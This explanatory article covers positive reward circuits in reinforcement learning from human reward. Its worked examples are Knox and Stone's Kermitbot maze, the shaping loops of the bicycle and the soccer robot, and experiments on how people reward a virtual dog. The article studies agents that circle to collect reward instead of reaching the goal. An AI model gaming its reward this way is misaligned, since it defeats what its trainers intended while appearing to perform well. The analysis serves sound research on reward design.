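# Positive reward circuits: why agents that maximize a trainer's rewards can loop instead of finishing the task

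## Learning from a trainer's rewards: returns, discounting and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a way of teaching a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, receives a number after each action and learns to make the total as large as possible. The number is called a reward, even when it is negative. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, but a person can also supply it live by watching the agent and pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The computer scientist W. Bradley Knox, whose doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), is about this method, calls it interactive shaping. It is appealing because people who cannot program can use it to teach an agent what they want.

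The method's characteristic failure is the positive reward circuit, a repeatable sequence of actions that returns the agent to where it began with a net gain in reward. If the agent adds up its rewards over a long enough future, repeating this loop can be worth more to it than finishing the task. Engineers who write reward rules by hand had encountered these loops by the late 1990s. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Peter Stone, of the University of Texas at Austin, connected them to rewards given by people.

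*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) draws much of its evidence from a simulated robot named Kermitbot. Knox and Stone hired trainers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to teach the robot to find water as fast as possible in a maze of 30 cells. About every 800 milliseconds, the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put if it runs into a wall. Trainers press the slash key to reward it and the z key to punish it, and the screen flashes blue for reward and red for punishment. The shortest route to the water takes 19 moves. The trainers knew the maze because each had first driven the robot to the water three times by hand.

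Now take a trainer who presses the reward key whenever the robot moves the right way down a corridor and does nothing when it moves back. Forward pays, back costs nothing, forward pays again. A robot that maximizes the long-run sum has no reason to go on to the water, which ends the attempt and the income with it. Some trainers' robots did in fact never arrive. When Knox and Stone went through what 42 of the trainers had taught, they found at least one paying loop in 35 cases, enough to keep an agent circling for good if it counted all future reward equally. (The circling they watched on screen was in another task, where a simulated car has to rock its way up a hill.)

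### What the agent adds up

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook defines the terms. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and the next state. For Kermitbot, the state is the cell it stands in and the actions are the four moves. A policy assigns an action to every state, so Kermitbot's policy can be drawn as an arrow in each cell. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the calculation of the reward, so both the walls and a trainer with two keys are part of it.

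The agent does not try to maximize its next reward. It maximizes the return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the action after it, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. Four rewards of +1 in a row give a return of 4 at γ = 1, 3.44 at γ = 0.9, and 1 at γ = 0, where only the first reward counts. When chance affects the outcome, the agent maximizes the average return.

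If a reward of +1 arrives at every step forever, the return G equals 1 plus γ times the return from the next step on, which is also G, so G = 1/(1−γ). This gives a rough horizon for how far ahead γ reaches, which is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The table lists the horizon for the five values of γ that Knox and Stone tried on Kermitbot, along with the weight on a reward for the nineteenth and last move, which comes 18 steps after the reward for the first.

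| γ | Horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight of a reward 18 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step | 0 |
| 0.7 | about 3 steps | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.83 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 |

At γ = 0.7, a reward at the water hardly registers at the start of the maze, so the trainer has to reward steps along the way. At γ = 0.99, it counts almost in full. Rewards beyond the horizon still matter. With a steady reward, they make up a little over a third of the return at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

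Discounting can also be understood as a random chance of stopping. If the process stops with probability 1−γ after every step, the plain sum of rewards up to the stop has the same average as the discounted sum, and the process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) even calls it a mistake to think of the discounted setting as having an infinite horizon. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) cautions that the random stop has the same probability everywhere, whatever the agent does, so it may be a poor description of tasks that end because of where the agent goes, such as a maze with water in it.

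The discount factor γ applies per step, so the same γ can give very different horizons in seconds depending on how long the steps are. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes that the discount factor is part of the objective and not a physical time interval. Kermitbot's horizon of 100 steps at γ = 0.99 lasts 80 seconds. An earlier project that trained a prosthesis controller from human reward also used γ = 0.99, but its steps were 5 milliseconds long, so its horizon was half a second. Knox and Stone calculate that a reward one second ahead kept only about 13% of its weight for that agent.

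The terms for discounting can also be confusing. In their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone warn of loops "with low discounting (i.e., high discount factors)", and elsewhere they write of "low discount rates". Both phrases mean that γ is near 1. Discounting here is the amount by which a reward shrinks. At γ = 0.99 a reward loses 1% of its weight per step, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 1%, while γ = 0.9 corresponds to about 11%. But some textbooks use "discount rate" for γ itself, so in those books a high rate means little discounting. Giving the value of γ avoids the ambiguity. Agents with γ at or near 0 are also called "myopic" and have a short horizon, while "non-myopic" agents have γ near 1 and a long horizon.

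### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

An episodic task consists of separate attempts. When Kermitbot reaches the water, the episode ends, a new one begins at the start cell, and rewards in the new episode don't count toward the return of the old one. A continuing task has no such breaks. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013), Knox and Stone made the episodic task continuing by having a move into the water cell take the robot straight to the start cell while the rewards keep adding up. The trainer sees much the same thing in both versions, but in the continuing one the return also includes rewards given after the robot reaches the water.

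The appropriate values of γ depend on the kind of task. If every episode is sure to end, the return has finitely many terms and γ = 1 causes no problem. In a continuing task with γ = 1, an agent that collects +1 at every step and one that collects +1 at every second step both have infinite returns, so the return can't distinguish them. With γ below 1, both returns are finite and can be compared. However, *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes discounting as "a kind of mathematical hack" and shows that an optimal plan under discounting can miss a reachable goal.

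A state that ends an episode is called an absorbing state because theorists treat it as leading only to itself, with a reward of zero at every step. The finite sum of rewards in the episode then equals an infinite sum, so one definition of the return covers both tasks that end and tasks that go on forever. It also follows that the return from an absorbing state is zero. The trainer can still reward the move into that state, by as much as the keys allow, but cannot change the zero return that follows, which is the same for a goal as for a failure such as falling into a pit.

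A return of zero can be good or bad, depending on what the agent would get otherwise. A programmer who wants a robot to leave a maze quickly often sets the reward at −1 for every step before the exit. Every state inside the maze then has a negative return, so the zero outside is the best return available, and the robot learns to leave quickly. If a trainer mostly presses the reward key instead, states inside the maze tend to have positive returns, and staying becomes better than leaving.

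### From key presses to a reward function

People react late, so a trainer's key press may refer to an earlier move than the robot's current one. Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, published in 2009, accounts for this delay when it learns a reward model, a function that predicts the human reward for any action in any state. Each press counts as +1 or −1, and TAMER divides it among the moves that the trainer may have been reacting to, with shares that add up to 1. For Kermitbot, it assumes that the trainer was responding to something between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the press. If the robot began its current move 0.3 seconds before the trainer hit the reward key, 60% of that window falls in the current move and 40% in the one before, so the two moves receive +0.6 and +0.4. Several quick presses add up, so a trainer with two keys can still express strong approval. A move without any press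 gets zero. An ordinary regression method then fits a function to these labels. The function generalizes slightly between neighboring cells and changes a little with every move the robot makes. The agent calculates its return from this function's output, the reward r, rather than from the key presses themselves.

The agent therefore plans with rewards the trainer has not given. If the model currently predicts +0.6 for a certain move, the agent counts +0.6 for every future repetition of that move, whether or not the trainer would keep rewarding it. Recent systems rely on this deliberately. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) extends a method that trains agents on live human feedback and fits a reward model to that feedback, so that training can continue after the person leaves.

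The original form of TAMER picks whichever action has the highest predicted immediate reward, which is the same as maximizing the return at γ = 0. Using the model as a reward function and summing its output over a long future is a further step, and a disputable one. Knox and Stone acknowledged in 2012 that the trainer's signal might not be "reward" in the technical sense at all. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the view that it is not reward as the central theoretical contribution of this line of research. Later methods interpret a key press as information about which policy is right, or about how much better an action was than the agent's usual behavior. If either interpretation is correct, key presses should not be summed as rewards.

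### Two objectives

The task objective is what the trainer wants, which here is for the robot to reach the water as fast as possible. Knox and Stone fixed this objective in advance so that they could measure success by counting steps. Outside an experiment the trainer decides, and two people who train an agent to play Tetris may want different things, such as as many cleared lines as possible or a pile of blocks on the far right. The agent has no access to the task objective. As Knox and Stone point out, it has a record of its own states and actions and the rewards that came with them, so its designer has to give it a learning objective in terms of those rewards, such as the return at γ = 0.99 in an episodic task.

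An agent can find the policy with the highest return, follow it without mistakes, and still fail the task. Knox and Stone therefore distinguish two kinds of optimal policy. A policy is MDP-optimal if it maximizes the return in the Markov decision process (MDP), the formal model that includes the states, actions, rewards and discount factor γ. It is task-optimal if it does what the trainer wanted as well as possible.

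The standard advice for making the highest-return policy match the intended one is to reward what you want achieved, not how to achieve it. The textbook chapter gives the example of a chess program that is rewarded for capturing pieces and may learn to capture them and lose the game. This advice is for someone who writes the reward function, but in interactive shaping nobody writes one. The trainers give rewards press by press, and many of them reward the how, approving each move they would have made themselves. The designer can still set γ and choose between an episodic and a continuing task. The experiments vary these two settings and look for the ones under which the policy with the highest return is also the policy the trainer had in mind.

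For such a test the agent has to be good at maximizing, because otherwise a robot that gets lost might only be learning slowly. Knox and Stone therefore use a tiny maze. With 30 cells, the program can update its estimate of the return from every cell about 40 times between moves, and it catches up with a change in the reward model within a few moves. When a Kermitbot trained this way stays away from the water, they can attribute the failure to the objective.

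## How a loop comes to be worth more than finishing

A positive circuit is one kind of behavioral circuit, Knox and Stone's term for a sequence of moves that returns the agent to the state where the sequence began, whatever the rewards. When Kermitbot pushes against a wall and stays in place, it completes a circuit in one move. In a task with continuous states, such as driving a car up a hill, the agent rarely returns to exactly the same position and speed, but it can keep passing through the same small region of states, which has much the same effect.

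Some moves in a positive circuit may be punished. Only the net reward per lap matters, because the agent can repeat the lap any number of times but can reach the goal only once per episode.

### A corridor with a goal at the end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a straight corridor that ends at a goal. The trainer gives +1 for every step toward the goal and −0.5 for every step away from it. If the agent steps forward from the last cell before the goal, it receives 1, plus a bonus G if the trainer rewards arrival, and the episode ends, so it can earn nothing more. If it instead steps back and then forward again, it loses 0.5 and gains 1, returning to the same cell with a net gain of 0.5 after two moves.

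At γ = 1, the agent can do n laps and then finish, for a return of 0.5n + 1 + G. Each extra lap adds 0.5, so the agent always does better by postponing the finish, and its return is infinite if it never finishes. Raising G does not help, because the agent loses nothing by postponing the bonus. With a bonus of 1,000, it can earn another 1,000 by doing 2,000 laps first. The same holds for any finite bonus and any positive circuit, however small its net gain. This is the core of Knox and Stone's argument that in an episodic task with γ = 1, if the agent can get to a positive circuit, a policy with the highest return never reaches the goal.

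Infinite returns are all equal, so theory does not predict which of several positive circuits the agent will settle into. Knox and Stone therefore claim only, in a note to their 2012 paper, that the looping policy is one of the MDP-optimal policies.

The usual claim that γ = 1 is safe in an episodic task assumes that the agent reaches the absorbing state with probability 1 from any starting state, whatever policy it follows (Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). A corridor in which the agent can turn around does not meet this condition. With a reward of −1 per step, the violation is harmless, because a policy that never ends has a return of minus infinity and the agent avoids it. With rewards that are positive on balance, the same policy has a return of plus infinity.

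### The same corridor below γ = 1

Discounting makes the loop's return finite, so the agent has something to compare. Let L be the return from stepping back and forth forever, starting in the last cell. The step back gives −0.5, the step forward gives 1 one move later, which is worth γ, and after two moves the agent stands where it began with the same prospects, worth γ²L. So L = −0.5 + γ + γ²L, which gives

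L = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

Finishing at once gives a return of 1 + G at any γ. The table compares the returns from looping and finishing for the values of γ that Knox and Stone tried on Kermitbot.

| γ | Finishing, without a bonus | Stepping back and forth forever | Bonus G needed to make finishing better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 | none |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 | more than 1.11 |
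| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | more than 23.6 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | no bonus is enough |

Without a bonus, looping forever earns more than finishing when L > 1. This is equivalent to γ² + γ − 1.5 > 0, so the changeover is at γ = (√7 − 1)/2, or about 0.82. If the agent does n laps and then finishes, its return is a weighted average of L and 1 + G, with weight γ²ⁿ on finishing, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The agent therefore either finishes at once or never does, and a small change in γ across the changeover switches it from one to the other.

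For a circuit of any length, the returns from its states average exactly r̄/(1 − γ), where r̄ is the average reward per move and 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon. The corridor loop averages 0.25 per move, and at γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 moves, so its returns average 25. The return is 24.6 from the cell next to the goal, where the punishment comes first, and 25.4 from the cell behind it, where the reward comes first.

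Knox and Stone give the example of a circuit that averages 0.5 reward per move at γ = 0.99. By the same formula, its states are worth 50 on average, so, as they note, at least one of them has a return of about 50 or higher. (The 2012 paper misprints the sum as 100, though the surrounding sentence has 50, and the longer 2014 article corrects it.) If a trainer gave +1 for each of the 19 correct moves to Kermitbot's water, the direct route would be worth 17.4 at the same γ. The circuit is worth nearly three times as much, though its moves earn half as much reward on average.

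When the corridor is lengthened to 19 moves, the agent's best plan at γ = 0.99 is to walk forward 18 times, collecting +1 for each step, and then move back and forth between the last two cells forever. This is worth 37.1, against 17.4 for walking straight into the goal. An agent that follows this plan maximizes its return exactly, but someone watching would see faultless progress until the final step and might conclude that the agent had not yet understood what the goal was.

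One way for the trainer to break the loop is to give a large enough bonus for reaching the goal, but this is difficult. At γ = 0.99, the bonus has to exceed 23.6, which takes about 24 extra key presses, and TAMER would have to credit all of them to a single 0.8-second move. Each update also moves the reward model only about a fifth of the way toward a new label. The agent would therefore have to reach the goal several times before the model learned the full bonus, and an agent that has begun to loop doesn't reach the goal.

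The other way is to punish the step back harder. If the trainer takes away p for it, finishing is worth more than looping once p is greater than γ² + γ − 1. This threshold is 0.19 at γ = 0.7, 0.71 at γ = 0.9 and 0.97 at γ = 0.99, so with a long horizon the trainer has to punish each wrong step about as strongly as they reward each right one. A trainer who ignores wrong steps (p = 0) gets a looping agent from γ = 0.62 upward.

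Knox and Stone doubt that a live trainer would correct the problem, even though the trainer can see the agent dithering and change tactics. The trainer would have to leave the reward model without any positive circuits, including those that involve walls and side passages, and they suspect that rewarding in this way may be "severely unnatural" for a person. From this conjecture, they hypothesize that in episodic tasks with a goal, algorithms with a low γ would generally perform better by the trainer's own standard.

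Random endings and time limits can also make a loop less attractive. If each move has a 1% chance of ending the episode by accident, the loop is worth 24.6 at γ = 1 instead of infinity, because the random ending has the same effect as discounting at γ = 0.99. A cap on episode length also keeps the return finite. For the simulated car, Knox and Stone ended any episode that had lasted 400 steps. In the corridor, 400 steps of shuffling would earn 100 at γ = 1, so the same cap would make the return finite but would not get the agent to go to the goal.

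### A constant added to every step

Individual punishments matter less in all this than the general level of the rewards, and this can be made exact. Suppose someone adds a constant c to the reward for every step of an episodic task and leaves everything else alone. A policy that ends the episode after T steps then gains

c + γc + γ²c + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or simply cT at γ = 1. A policy that never ends gains c/(1 − γ). The gain depends on the policy only through T, the time the agent takes to end the episode. If every policy took the same time, the constant would change nothing. The table gives the gain for c = +1.

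| γ | Episode ends after 19 steps | Episode ends after 100 steps | Episode never ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.9 | 8.65 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 1 | 19 | 100 | infinite |

With a short horizon, the constant adds nearly the same amount to every policy's return. At γ = 0.7, an agent that never arrives collects about 0.004 more from it than an agent that arrives in 19 steps. At γ = 0.99, it collects about 83 more, because it keeps receiving the constant after the other agent has finished.

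The corridor's loop comes from a constant reward contained in the trainer's +1 and −0.5. These rewards are equivalent to +0.25 on every step, with a further +0.75 for a step forward or −0.75 for a step back. Over a lap, the +0.75 and −0.75 cancel, apart from a small discounting effect, so the agent's gain from looping comes from the constant. Rewards of +0.75 and −0.75 alone would favor stepping forward by the same margin, but would not make looping worthwhile at any γ.

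A goal bonus has to make up for the constant c that the agent gives up on every step after it finishes, which is worth cγ/(1 − γ), or 99c at γ = 0.99. A bonus of that size restores the ranking of policies from before the constant was added, and its size does not depend on how far away the goal was. The agent would be equally well off if the goal state kept giving it c forever, because the loss arises only from the convention that the return from an absorbing state is zero.

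A negative c instead rewards the agent for ending the episode soon. A programmer who sets −1 per step intends this, but the agent gains from any early ending, including a bad one. For example, Kermitbot might start 19 moves from the water and one move from a pit, with −1 for every move, no bonus for the water and no extra penalty for the pit. At γ = 0.99, walking to the water has a return of −17.4 and jumping into the pit has a return of −1, so the agent jumps unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 16.4 for the pit or a large enough bonus for the water.

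Knox and Stone considered making every signal from the trainer negative to push the agent to finish quickly. They rejected the idea because they wanted an algorithm that works without knowing the kind of task in advance. TAMER agents had already learned to balance a pole on a cart, a task in which the episode ends when the pole falls. All-negative signals would favor dropping the pole at once, so in that task the signals should be positive. The right sign for an episodic task therefore depends on whether its ending is good or bad, which is what the trainer is trying to teach.

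Programmers still run into this when they reward each step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions that language models write, warns that a bonus on every step of a task that terminates can favor long attempts or delay the task's end. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate this way, but it can still change which route the agent prefers.

### The bicycle and the soccer robot

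Engineers first ran into positive circuits while doing reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards along the way because the reward for the task itself comes too rarely to learn from. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, according to a passage that Klassen quotes, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

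On any circle, the bicycle heads toward the goal for half of the way and away from it for the other half. It was rewarded for the first half and not penalized for the second, just as in a corridor whose trainer ignores steps back. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells the story with the bicycle riding in small circles near the goal and earning reward for being close to it. In the original, the circles were wide and lay around the start, and the bicycle earned reward just for heading toward the goal, so it could have done so at any distance.

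Klassen models the bicycle example as a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. To help the agent, a programmer then adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, twice the corridor's rewards. The slides assume γ = 1, so going back and forth earns more than reaching the goal. With discounting, the result depends on how long the horizon is. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 49.2, and the agent goes to the goal. The loop becomes worth more than the goal only at about γ = 0.995. A large reward for finishing can thus hide a positive circuit at one value of γ, and the agent can start looping when a designer raises γ slightly for an unrelated reason.

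The soccer robot is the other standard case. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, and it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* attributes the example to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) models the behavior as toggling between two states, touching and not touching. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, lecture slides from a course at Brown University, explains that the touch rewards add up until they exceed the reward for scoring. If a touch earns 1, letting go earns 0 and the robot alternates between the two, the corridor formula with p = 0 gives the loop a value of 49.7 at γ = 0.99. A robot that could score on its next move would do so only if a goal were worth more than about 50 touches.

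Ng and colleagues traced well-known "bugs" of this kind to extra rewards that are not differences in a potential, a number that the programmer assigns to each state. Rewards that are such differences cannot make a loop worthwhile, because at γ = 1 they sum to zero on any path that returns to its starting state.

Circling alone does not prove that a loop with positive total reward is the cause. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents with a limited view had to cross a small grid, with extra rewards computed by breadth-first search, a method for finding shortest paths. Three of ten training runs never learned the task, and almost every episode in those runs lasted until the time limit of 324 steps. This looks like a typical positive circuit, because agents earned a total of 2.51 to 2.77 in episodes that ran out of time and 2.11 to 2.14 in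 episodes that reached the goal.

The experimenters then shifted the extra rewards so that delay would reduce the agent's total reward, and trained ten more agents. In the runs that learned, episodes that timed out now received −0.61 to −0.85 in extra reward, and those that reached the goal received only −0.10 to −0.16. Yet two of the ten runs still failed, and the loop rate of the trained agents was 0.47, compared with 0.41 before the shift. Ten runs are few, and the cause remains unknown. Still, the experiment is a reason to check the reward function for a circuit instead of inferring one from the agent's behavior, because an agent can also circle when it has not learned enough, and changing the rewards may not fix that.

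### What changes when the reward comes from a person

Knox and Stone credit the bicycle paper and Ng and colleagues with identifying the general problem. They say only its connection to human reward and to episodes is new.

When a human trainer gives the rewards, positive circuits should be expected rather than treated as an occasional mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their own reward function, so when the bicycle circled they could find the missing punishment and add it. They also had a separate goal to check the result against. A trainer at a keyboard writes no function and probably does not know what the presses add up to. Knox and Stone deliberately did not tell their trainers the numeric value of a press. If people habitually give more reward than punishment, for which the next section has the data, then the reward model contains something like the positive constant c, and some circuit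 in it will probably give a positive total reward. This can happen without any error by the trainer, who may approve only of good moves and still produce a reward model under which the best policy is to stay away from the goal.

TAMER's way of dividing credit among moves does not protect against this either. If the trainer presses a key late, a step back may get some of the reward meant for a step forward. But when the agent is moving back and forth, both steps belong to the same loop. The shares of each press add up to 1, so dividing them wrongly shifts reward within the loop without changing the total.

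A positive circuit has the same return whether or not the task ends at the goal, but finishing stops the agent's rewards only in an episodic task. If the agent kept receiving rewards after the goal, adding a constant c to every reward would raise every policy's return by c/(1 − γ) and would no longer favor delay. Knox and Stone therefore went on to test a continuing version of the maze. The bicycle and soccer robot examples had drawn attention to the rewards themselves, so Ng and colleagues proposed a rule for choosing them. Knox and Stone could not impose a rule on their trainers, so they varied γ and whether reaching the goal ended the task.

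The usual values of γ are a poor match for human reward. Knox and Stone note that when a programmer writes the reward function, γ is rarely below 0.9, and in episodic tasks with a goal it is conventionally 1. Earlier projects that trained agents from human reward had mostly used lower values, though no one had remarked on the pattern. Two of them used 0.75 and another used 0.7, all below the 0.82 at which the corridor agent begins to loop. Their designers may have found that these values worked, and the corridor example suggests this was because low values prevent looping. But the example's rewards are invented, and the threshold depends on them. It drops to 0.62 if the trainer never punishes and disappears if the trainer punishes as much as they reward. For a real trainer, it depends on how that person uses the two keys.

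## Why people's rewards contain loops that pay

An agent would gain nothing by looping if its trainer punished every step back as strongly as they rewarded every step forward. To find out what trainers do in practice, researchers first counted how many of a trainer's signals are positive, and later checked directly whether the signals add up to a gain on some loop.

### More reward than punishment

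Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video game, to bake a cake. The robot had to fetch flour and eggs, mix them in a bowl and put a tray in the oven. Trainers dragged the mouse up to give a positive reward and down to give a negative one, with any value between −1 and +1. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's rewards were positive.

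To check whether trainers gave mostly positive rewards only because the robot was getting better at baking, Thomaz and colleagues looked at the first quarter of each session, when the robot did little right. Most trainers already gave more positive than negative rewards then. Knox and Stone later revisited these results and put the number at 16 of 18.

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations. People may treat the robot as a social being that needs encouragement, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have felt that punishment did not work. The robot's learning algorithm produces no immediate reaction to a reward or a punishment, so a trainer who punished a mistake and saw nothing change might have concluded that the robot was ignoring them. Thomaz and colleagues proposed testing this by making the robot undo its last action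 after a punishment.

Data from TAMER agents make it less likely that the second explanation accounts for all of the bias, because these agents act on the predicted immediate reward and so respond to punishment fairly quickly. Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative rewards from 27 people who taught such agents Tetris and 19 who taught them to drive the simulated car up its hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and one car trainer gave equal amounts. Eight Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear ten lines in a game, and many of these agents averaged less than one line. All eight still gave more positive reward than negative, so success can't explain the bias.

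Sophie's trainers gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and 69.8% of those rewards were positive. As a rough estimate, if every reward had size 1, the average would be about +0.4 per reward and +0.3 per action, which is the constant c from the previous section. The robot calculated its return at γ = 0.75, where +0.3 on every step is worth 1.2 even if the attempt never ends. With that setting, 17 of the 18 trainers taught it to bake the cake. At γ = 0.99, the same constant would be worth 30.

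Trainers also rewarded things the robot had not done yet. The game let them attach a reward to an object, and 15 of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was on the shelf. No correct step leaves the robot looking at an empty bowl on the shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted these rewards as hints to pick the bowl up. The algorithm instead credits the reward to whatever the robot just did, such as turning toward the shelf. An agent with a long horizon could collect more reward by repeatedly turning away and back.

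The share of positive rewards is only indirect evidence of loops. It depends on which moves the agent happened to make, and a good agent gives its trainer more to approve of. It also doesn't show how the rewards are spread over the moves. A trainer could give 90% positive rewards without creating a loop, as long as the rare step back was punished heavily enough.

### Twenty-four moves beside a garden

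In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues looked for these loops in people's rewards to learn what people think a reward does. A trainer may see a reward as an incentive, something the learner wants more of, or as a message from which the learner works out what behavior the trainer has in mind. If the learner has only one choice to make, such as which lever to press, both views lead to the same rewards. Over a sequence of moves, they can lead to different ones. Rewarding each correct step tells a learner who reads rewards as messages exactly what to do, but it gives a learner who collects rewards a reason to go back and repeat the step. A trainer who sees rewards as incentives should therefore avoid positive circuits, or remove them once the learner begins to exploit them.

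A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a square of nine tiles and should walk two tiles up and two tiles right to reach the house in the top right corner. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog should stay out of.

In Experiment 1a, 39 trainers from Amazon Mechanical Turk watched 24 dogs make one move each, covering every step from one tile to a neighboring one. After each move, the trainer responded using a slider, which Ho and colleagues coded from −1 to 1: a mild shock (−1), scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0), praise (0.5) and a few treats (1). Every dog had a different color so that trainers would judge each move by itself.

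To tell whether a loop's rewards outweigh its punishments, one has to know whether some praise makes up for a scolding. Ho and colleagues asked the trainers whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, and 35 of the 39 thought it would. The trainers were evenly divided on a shock followed by a biscuit, with 16 on each side and 7 undecided. Ho and colleagues then checked five loops against each trainer's own answers. They counted pacing between two path tiles as a positive circuit only if the trainer had rewarded both directions. By this standard, 36 of the 39 trainers produced at least one positive circuit, and the count requires no assumption about γ or about how many praises a shock is worth.

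They also used the slider values to compute the policy with the highest return at γ = 0.99 for each trainer, then followed it from tile to tile. In 38 of 39 cases, the dog came back to a tile it had already visited. This is a harder test than checking for a loop with a net gain, because such a loop can still be worth less than going home.

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), the first report of the experiment, also gives a figure of 36 out of 39, but there it is the number of trainers whose slider values added up to a gain on one particular loop of six moves. The dog walks up, up and right, which takes it to the tile next to the house, then turns down into the garden, goes down again, and steps left to where it started. Three of these moves follow the path, one leaves the garden and two are wrong. The average trainer's rewards for the loop added up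 to +1.20.

### Loops without a positive bias

These trainers were not generous overall, with an average response of −0.03 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) and a median of exactly zero. This differs from the earlier studies partly because every trainer here judged every move once, including the bad ones, whereas a live agent soon stops making many of its mistakes.

Giving equal amounts of reward and punishment does not by itself prevent positive circuits. Every step on the square has an opposite step, and the two together make a loop of two moves. Ten of these pairs don't involve the house, where the walk ends. Suppose a trainer's ratings for these twenty moves add up to zero. If one pair has a negative total, another must have a positive one, so at γ = 1 the trainer can avoid a positive circuit only if every pair cancels exactly, for example with +0.5 for a step in one direction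 and −0.5 for the step back. A trainer whose pairs don't all cancel can therefore avoid positive circuits only by giving more punishment than reward across the twenty moves.

A positive circuit can arise even if the trainer has no general positive bias. The trainer only has to reward some intermediate steps more than they punish the way back. A positive bias makes such circuits more likely and increases the net reward from each loop.

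Ho and colleagues sorted the trainers by how they responded and found two common styles. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded the correct action in each place and punished other actions. Sixteen responded to the tile the dog stepped onto, and rewarded a step along the path even when the dog was walking away from the house. The other eight fell into small groups. In the 2015 version, they sorted the same trainers with a different measure of similarity and found two groups of 17, with five trainers left over. Only one trainer in that version gave rewards in a way that would suit a reward-maximizing dog.

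Rewarding any permitted tile creates the easiest loop, since the dog can pace up and down the path without being punished. Suppose a trainer praises every step along the path (+0.5) and gives treats for entering the house (+1). Pacing forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is more than the treats for any discount factor γ above 0.5. If the trainer gave nothing for steps away from the house, pacing would be worth more only for γ above about 0.78.

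Most of these 16 trainers had understood the task. When Ho and colleagues asked them beforehand to describe what they would be teaching, only five failed to mention the house. The trainers may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and to go home later. They may also have assumed that the dog sees path and garden as two kinds of ground and would learn faster from feedback about the kind of ground it was on.

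One objection is that the slider mixes typical incentives (a shock and a treat) with typical messages (scolding and praise). Experiment 1b separated them. Forty people used a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and another forty used a scale from harsh scolding to strong praise. The rewards contained at least one positive circuit for 36 trainers in the first group and 35 in the second. In both groups, about two thirds of the trainers (28 and 27 of 40) gave a net positive reward for pacing without leaving the path.

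### When the dog gets better

People who judge single moves by different dogs can't adjust their rewards as a dog learns. A trainer might reward each step generously at first and stop once the dog knows the way, which would eventually remove the loops. To test this, 37 people in Experiment 2a each trained one dog for eight days, with up to six moves a day. The dog followed a script whatever the trainer did. It moved at random for two days, improved over the next three, and walked the route perfectly on days six and seven. The trainers don't seem to have noticed the script, since all of them rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive. On day eight the dog walked the six-move loop.

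Trainers lowered their rewards for correct steps by about 0.03 a day, but on the last day they still gave about 0.65 for a correct step before the final one. According to the 2015 version, 24 of the 37 trainers gave a net positive reward for the loop.

Experiment 2b gave 41 other trainers more time to withdraw their rewards. The dog walked perfectly for seven days and took the loop on day 12. By then the reward for a correct step had fallen from about 0.9 to 0.43, and the gain from the loop had nearly disappeared.

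| Experiment | Trainers | Perfect days before the loop | Average reward for the whole loop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | none (single moves) | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| 2a | 37 | 2 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| 2b | 41 | 7 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

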